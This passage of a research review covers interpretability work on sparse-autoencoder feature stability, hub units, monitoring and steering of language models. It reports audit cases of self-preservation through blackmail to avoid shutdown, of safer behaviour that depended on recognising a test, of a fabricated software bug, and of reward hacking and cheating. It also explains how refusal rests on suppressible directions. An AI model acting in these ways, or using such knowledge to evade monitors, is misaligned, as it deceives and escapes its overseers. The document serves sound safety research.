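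In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule, requiring only that some feature in the other SAE have a similar decoder direction. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of SAEs of three sizes.

| Source | Features in each SAE | Average share found in another SAE |
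|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| Same | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Same | 32,768 | 54.5% |

Studies use different rules for matching features, so only figures from the same source are directly comparable. Larger dictionaries overlap less between runs. Longer training increases the overlap, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues, who call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other SAEs, found that about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens. Older SAEs that penalize total activation were more stable than SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token, but they reconstructed activations less accurately.

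Unstable features can still reflect structure in the network. Suppose a network uses a plane within its activation space, and one SAE describes the plane with features pointing east and north. Another SAE could describe the same plane just as well with features pointing northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one SAE spanned nearly the same region as those of another. In an artificial data set with 100 known features, they confined 20 to a shared plane. Each of those 20 had about a one-in-four chance of reappearing, while the other 80 nearly always reappeared.

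Stability also helps show whether features come from training. In a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any SAE features were stable, although many still received plausible labels.

### Carrying a graph from one SAE to another

If two SAEs divide up the same network differently, the connections between their features will differ too. Li measured how much of one SAE's attribution graph can be rebuilt from another's. The experiment had eight runs, each of which trained a pair of SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of the same Pythia-70M model. Six runs had different dictionary seeds, and the other two had the same starting point but saw the training data in a different order.

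Let D be a matrix of the directions in which the layer-3 features write, and E a matrix of the directions from which the layer-4 features read. If J describes how small changes at layer 3 affect layer 4, the graph is

W = E · J · D

J is the same for every SAE because the network is the same. Li wrote each direction in SAE A as a combination of a few directions in SAE B, so that D_A ≈ D_B · M and E_A ≈ N · E_B. It follows that

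W_A ≈ N · E_B · J · D_B · M = N · W_B · M

and one graph can be calculated from the other. Li scored each attempt by the share of the graph's squared weights that it reproduced, so a perfect copy scores 1 and an empty graph scores 0.

| Part of A's graph to rebuild | How it was rebuilt from B's graph | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All features | each feature matched with at most one other | 0.22 |
| All features | combinations of a few features | 0.57 |
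| Features selected at the token | combinations, using all of B's features | 0.85 |
| Features selected at the token | combinations, using only those B selects at the token | 0.47 |

An ordinary attribution graph includes only the selected features, so the last row is the realistic case. The graph loses a lot in that case because A's connections partly run through features that B represents but does not select. Li recovered 73% of the difference between 0.85 and 0.47 by restoring the tenth of B's unselected features closest to the selection cutoff, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Li describes the lost part as lying "just below the cutoff", but that tenth contains about 1,600 features, 50 times as many as the SAE selects (32 of 16,384 per token). The loss was nearly as large for the two runs with the same starting point.

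Only 20% of the layer-3 and layer-4 write directions in one SAE corresponded to a single direction in another, which is the more serious difficulty for hubs. A feature with 40 connections in one SAE may instead correspond to several features in the other that each share some of those connections. Li didn't compare degrees. A high score wouldn't guarantee matching degrees either, because squaring gives most of the weight to strong connections, while a count of connections includes many weak ones.

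### Are hubs more stable than other units?

There is some evidence that important SAE features are more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features from an SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Removing stable features did much more harm than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so removing the unstable group did less harm even though it was active about 1.6 times as often in total.

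The groups weren't matched for strength, however, and stable features more often have very large activations. The training objective may also partly explain the result. SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, so every SAE is most likely to find strong, common features, whether or not the network depends on them.

The relationship between stability and frequency is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that all nine of their SAEs shared the most frequently active features, and none shared the least frequent. But they report that many unshared features were active more often than shared ones. If highly connected features are mostly the common ones, these results are evidence both for and against their being stable across training runs.

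*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examines the weights of a small transformer that matches brackets and finds that some attention heads do almost nothing, yet account for a substantial part of the differences between seeds. Nothing in training pushes these heads to be alike, because later weights don't use their output. Heads that the task needs are presumably under more pressure to converge.

All this evidence compares broad groups of units, but hubs are extreme cases. The average stable feature could do more damage than the average unstable one even if the most damaging 1% were mostly unstable. The massive activations in Pythia-410M also show that a role can recur reliably across training runs while chance determines which coordinate fills it.

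### A test that would settle it

No study appears to have identified the hubs of one network, matched them by function with units in independently trained networks, and checked whether those units are hubs too. Nandan and colleagues come closest, but they compare universal neurons with other neurons as groups and don't check whether a neuron whose deletion damages one model has a counterpart whose deletion damages another equally.

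A direct test would use at least five model seeds and match units by their activations on one set of texts. On other texts, it would measure each unit's degree, corrected for how often the unit is active, and the damage from deleting it. The researcher would then rank the matched units in each model and compare the rankings. With n units and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

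where d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. If five units rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one model and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the other, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Degree and damage need separate correlations.

Most units are not hubs, so ρ mainly describes the ordinary ones. The researcher should also report what share of the top 1% of units in one model have counterparts in the top 1% of another, where chance would give 1%. Hubs without a counterpart must count as failures. Otherwise a study of GPT-2 Medium neurons could report excellent agreement based on only the 1.3% of neurons that match. Because depth and weight size affect damage, the researcher should also check whether the agreement holds among units from the same layer with similar weights.

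For SAE features, a low correlation could come from the SAEs rather than the networks. Training two SAEs on the same network would show the highest correlation to expect. If the degrees of their features had a correlation of only 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 between two different networks would be evidence that the hubs recur. Comparing neurons avoids this problem, and the five GPT-2 Small models are public, so their neurons would be the easiest place to start.

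## Trials of hubs for auditing, monitoring and steering

A network can depend on a unit that is useless to monitor. A monitor learns from a unit only to the extent that the unit's value varies, and some of the values whose removal does the most damage hardly vary at all. If a unit takes the value v with probability p(v), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

On average, one reading of the unit can't tell a monitor more than H bits about anything else, including whether the model is about to do harm. Compare two units:

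- always 1,000: H = −1 · log₂ 1 = 0 bits
- 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the rest: H = −½ · log₂ ½ − ½ · log₂ ½ = 1 bit

A monitor can get information only from a unit whose activation varies, even if deleting that unit changes nothing and deleting a constant unit would break the model.

Massive activations are nearly constant, so monitoring them reveals almost nothing about the text. They might still help to detect faults. If such a value left its usual range once in a million readings, checking whether it was in range would provide only about 0.00002 bits per reading on average, but the one unusual reading would provide about 20 bits. That reading would probably indicate a failed calculation or altered weights rather than a harmful plan.

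A unit's entropy is only an upper limit on the information it can provide about behavior. A unit that switches between 0 and 1 at random has an entropy of 1 bit but provides no information about behavior. A good unit to monitor has to vary with the behavior in question, and a unit can be large, have many connections or cause severe damage when removed without doing so.

### Monitoring patterns of connection

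Two studies monitored how strongly units vary together rather than their individual values. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer while a model read a text, then trained a simple probe to predict the model's perplexity on that text from these correlations. In three small models, the correlations explained 85% to 91% of the variance in perplexity, compared with 39% to 43% for activations. The strongest 1% of correlations alone explained more than 60%.

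The comparison is somewhat uneven because a layer with 768 neurons has almost 295,000 pairs, so the probe has many more numbers to work with. Zheng and colleagues found that largely the same neurons are hubs whatever the input, so knowing which neurons are hubs reveals little about the current text. The useful information must lie in how the correlations change from one text to another.

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models*, used a similar method to detect hallucinated answers in three models that take both images and text. Their detector was right 79% to 91% of the time, compared with 65% to 66% for a baseline that used only the average word vectors of the question and answer. They present this as evidence that the correlations contain relevant information, not as a competitive detector. A probe trained on ordinary activations would be a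 stronger baseline.

### Audits with the J-lens

J-space, the set of word-related directions that many parts of Claude models share, is a more promising place to look. Its contents change from token to token, and each direction comes with a word an auditor can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to six scenarios from alignment audits of Claude models. In one, an AI assistant with access to a company's email discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. While Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails, before it had written anything, the lens's top words included "leverage", "survival" and "shutdown". They also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model recognized the scenario as a test.

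To test whether this recognition affected the model's behavior, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times with and without the removal.

| Outcome | Intact model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
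| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model's good behavior thus depended partly on its recognizing the test, which makes such tests less reliable for predicting behavior in real situations. In the large majority of runs, though, the altered model still refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons. Removing 28 unrelated J-lens directions as a control would show how much of the change comes from general disruption.

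In another audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them without saying why. The lens's top words at that point included "injection" and "fraud". Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. As it made that decision, the lens showed "panic" and then "fake". These are individual transcripts, so they show what the lens can reveal but not how often.

Models deliberately trained to misbehave provide more systematic evidence. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which also made it misbehave in other ways. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens's top ten words at the start of the model's answers often included words such as "fake" and "secretly", which almost never appeared there for a normally trained model. These words were already common after the cheating model had trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. On prompts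 unrelated to coding, the lens showed nothing unusual.

A second model had the hidden aim of raising its scores by exploiting biases in the reward models that grade answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the baseline model, and the older logit lens didn't find them in the misaligned model.

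But in both cases the researchers knew what the model was hiding, so they knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to read the full lists or search for many suspicious words. A broad search would produce false alarms, since "fake" could also appear when a model reads about counterfeit watches.

Gurnee and colleagues also caution that a model might carry out sufficiently practiced misbehavior without using J-space, just as it handles routine processing. A suspicious word in J-space is therefore a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

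### Hubs without labels

The J-lens doesn't help with hubs that have no words attached, and some hubs, like many of those in Geneformer, have no label of any kind. If an auditor examines only labeled hubs and finds nothing suspicious, the result is not evidence about the unlabeled ones.

Even a correct label may mislead an auditor about how much control a feature provides, because it often describes what activates the feature rather than what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which directly influence the next words. One input feature was strongly active on words like "primary". Amplifying it did not make the model write about anything related, and at high strength the model just repeated the word "school".

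The alternative is to change each candidate first, measure the effect on the model's behavior, and interpret only the candidates with strong effects. A feature then doesn't need a label to be selected. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They steered GPT-4o with 1,000 features and then interpreted the ten that had the strongest effects.

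### Targets chosen by contrasting behavior

To steer a model, researchers usually add a multiple of some direction d to the residual stream:

h′ = h + α · d

where α sets the strength. Wang and colleagues chose their directions by comparing a well-behaved model with a badly behaved one, without counting connections. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Using an SAE with 2.1 million features, they ranked features by how much their average activation on 44 prompts rose after the fine-tuning. The 1,000 features that they tested came from the top of this ranking.

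The most effective feature, "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The main side effect was incoherent answers, which the researchers limited to 10%. Steering toward the feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also restored good behavior.

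The same feature also worked well as a monitor, since the change in its activation perfectly separated the aligned fine-tuned models from the misaligned ones. This is partly because Wang and colleagues found it by looking for features that become more active in misaligned models. Two other results are harder to explain that way. The feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while misalignment first appeared in the tests at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

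Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering experiments in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They picked 126 of the features that had changed most, mainly by reading labels, and found that 25 could induce misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

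Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with features picked at random from the 200 that had changed most. With incoherence limited to 10%, the highest misalignment rate a feature could induce averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for those chosen by label. Labels are therefore a useful guide to which features induce misalignment, although the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some whose labels don't suggest it.

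Steering with single features also reduced misalignment, from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model and from 27.5% to 1.3% in a Gemma model. It did not reduce the number of incoherent answers. In two of the four models, the feature that best induced misalignment did not reliably remove it, so the two effects need separate tests.

Neither the size of a feature's change nor how often it was active predicted how well it steered. This is some evidence against choosing steering targets by size of change, or by co-activation degree, which depends heavily on frequency. The evidence on frequency is weak because the correlation of 0.17 comes from only 23 features, so a true correlation of 0.5 would not be surprising. All 23 had also already proved effective, so the result doesn't show whether frequently active features are more likely to be effective.

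Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters, such as a jester or an oracle. They subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for ordinary answers and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The direction along which the characters vary most is similar and worked about equally well for steering, so in this case a criterion based on variance found nearly the same target as a behavioral contrast.

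To keep a model in its usual role, they set a lower limit τ on its position along the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h + v · max(τ − h·v, 0)

With τ = 5, an activation at position 3 moves up to 5, while one at 7 stays where it is. Most steering methods would push both. The researchers applied this rule, called activation capping, to 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and limits using these same measures, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

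Pushing models far from the Assistant end often led to mystical or theatrical prose, and output quality eventually declined. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that values of the limit τ calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. If the model's normal position in a language is below the English limit, capping alters even its ordinary answers. If it is far above the limit, the model can drift a long way before capping takes effect.

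The axis is useful for monitoring but far from sufficient on its own. Lu and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between a model's position on the axis in one turn and its rate of harmful answers in the next, so position explains 15% to 27% of the variance. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

### Targets chosen by connections

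In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) chose which neurons to target in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M by counting how many groups of related SAE features each neuron connects to, ignoring weak connections. About a third of the neurons with strong connections had only one or two, while a few "super-neurons" had more than 500. Amplifying a super-neuron changed the models' predictions much more than amplifying other neurons did, but masking a super-neuron changed predictions less than masking a neuron with fewer connections. Qin and colleagues contrast super-neurons with their own critical neurons, whose removal makes a model collapse.

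One possible explanation is that super-neurons are usually only weakly active. If a neuron's normal activation is 0.1, masking it removes an output of 0.1 times its weights, whereas raising the activation to 10 adds 9.9 times its weights. The second change is 99 times as large, and it reaches hundreds of groups of features at once, so its effect is strong but hard to target. Gong and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved toward the connected features, which doesn't show whether the model's answers remained useful. Nobody appears to have repeated the test in a large model.

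Steering groups of connected features can make it easier to produce a specific effect. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* steered groups of co-active features to change facts about countries, translations and verb forms, setting the strength separately for each task. Removing the group for a word's first letter apparently left information about its other letters intact. These groups are not hubs, since the study excluded the most common features from the start.

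A well-connected target such as J-space can also be useful in training. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's ethical principles. The model then behaved better on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in J-space. Removing the corresponding directions largely reversed the improvement. Training "super weights", by contrast, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

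For larger models, most of the evidence on highly connected units comes from deletion rather than steering. Zheng and colleagues deleted the 1% of neurons with the highest degree in Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell by between 45% and 70%. A drop from 80% correct to the 25% expected from guessing would be a 69% fall, so some of these models probably had little of the tested ability left. Deleting neurons ranked by degree does more harm than deleting neurons ranked by activation, according to He and colleagues.

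Both teams use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the residual stream, so some of these hubs may be outlier coordinates. If two unrelated coordinates vary with a standard deviation of 1, except at the first of 256 tokens, where both reach 100, their correlation is 0.97 and they look closely connected. A quick check would be to compare the hubs with the coordinates of known massive activations.

### Comparing the two ways of choosing

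No study appears to have directly compared steering targets chosen by connections with targets chosen by contrasting behaviors. The closest work examines a feature's neighbors, which are other features with similar directions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features with many close neighbors need less steering to change a model's behavior. A push of strength α along one feature's direction also moves the activation by α·c along a neighbor's direction, where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. With α = 4 and c = 0.5, each such neighbor receives a push of 2. These additional pushes reduce the amount of steering needed but make it less precise. Gong and colleagues likewise found that steering with one feature shifted predictions toward unrelated features whose directions overlapped with it.

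*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) combines both kinds of information, and reports that choosing the top features by behavioral contrast alone is not the best method. A feature's statistical relationship to a behavior can also differ greatly from the effect of steering with it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that a coefficient used to discover features was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. The study used very gentle steering, so stronger steering might give different results.

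A direct comparison would take one SAE and choose 50 features by degree, 50 by behavioral contrast and 50 at random, all active about equally often. Researchers would steer with each feature at the highest strength that keeps at least 90% of answers coherent, then measure the intended change and performance on unrelated tasks. Vetter and colleagues already used random features and a limit on incoherence, so the main addition would be the group chosen by degree.

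Until someone does this, the evidence favors behavioral contrast. Researchers have tested it on specific behaviors in models with up to 70 billion parameters and measured its side effects. The test of super-neurons used only two very small models and measured only a general shift in their predictions.

### Safeguards that rest on one direction

A direction that controls an important behavior is convenient to monitor and steer. But if a safeguard depends entirely on that direction, anything that suppresses the direction also disables the safeguard. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that many current models have this weakness in the way they refuse harmful requests. Several directions contribute to refusal, but losing just one can be enough to stop it.

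Backup safeguards help only if they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail in 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same attacks disable all three, the failure rate is still 10%.

Coalson and Hong propose training models to have several independent refusal directions. Each round of their method identifies the direction that refusal currently depends on, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests without that direction or any found in earlier rounds. To keep the model from refusing everything, the training also penalizes changes in its responses to harmless prompts.

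They tested the method on five models and six kinds of attack. Attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, 90.3% to 97.3% less often than against the original models. The trained models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, more than models with other strong defenses. Some of these prompts resembled harmful requests, and models often refuse such prompts even though they are harmless. The original Llama2-7B answered only 72% of them. All the attacks were prompts, so the results don't cover attackers who can alter the model's weights.

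Defenses that act on only a few features may also be too narrow. In a small study, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, 2026) found that removing the most active features did not mitigate attacks.

Redundant safeguards are harder to audit, however. Deleting any one of the refusal directions would do little damage, so ranking directions by damage would probably miss all of them. A monitor that tracked only one could raise a false alarm if that direction failed while the others still worked. Developers who train redundant safeguards into a model would therefore need to record which directions each training round produced and test them as a group.
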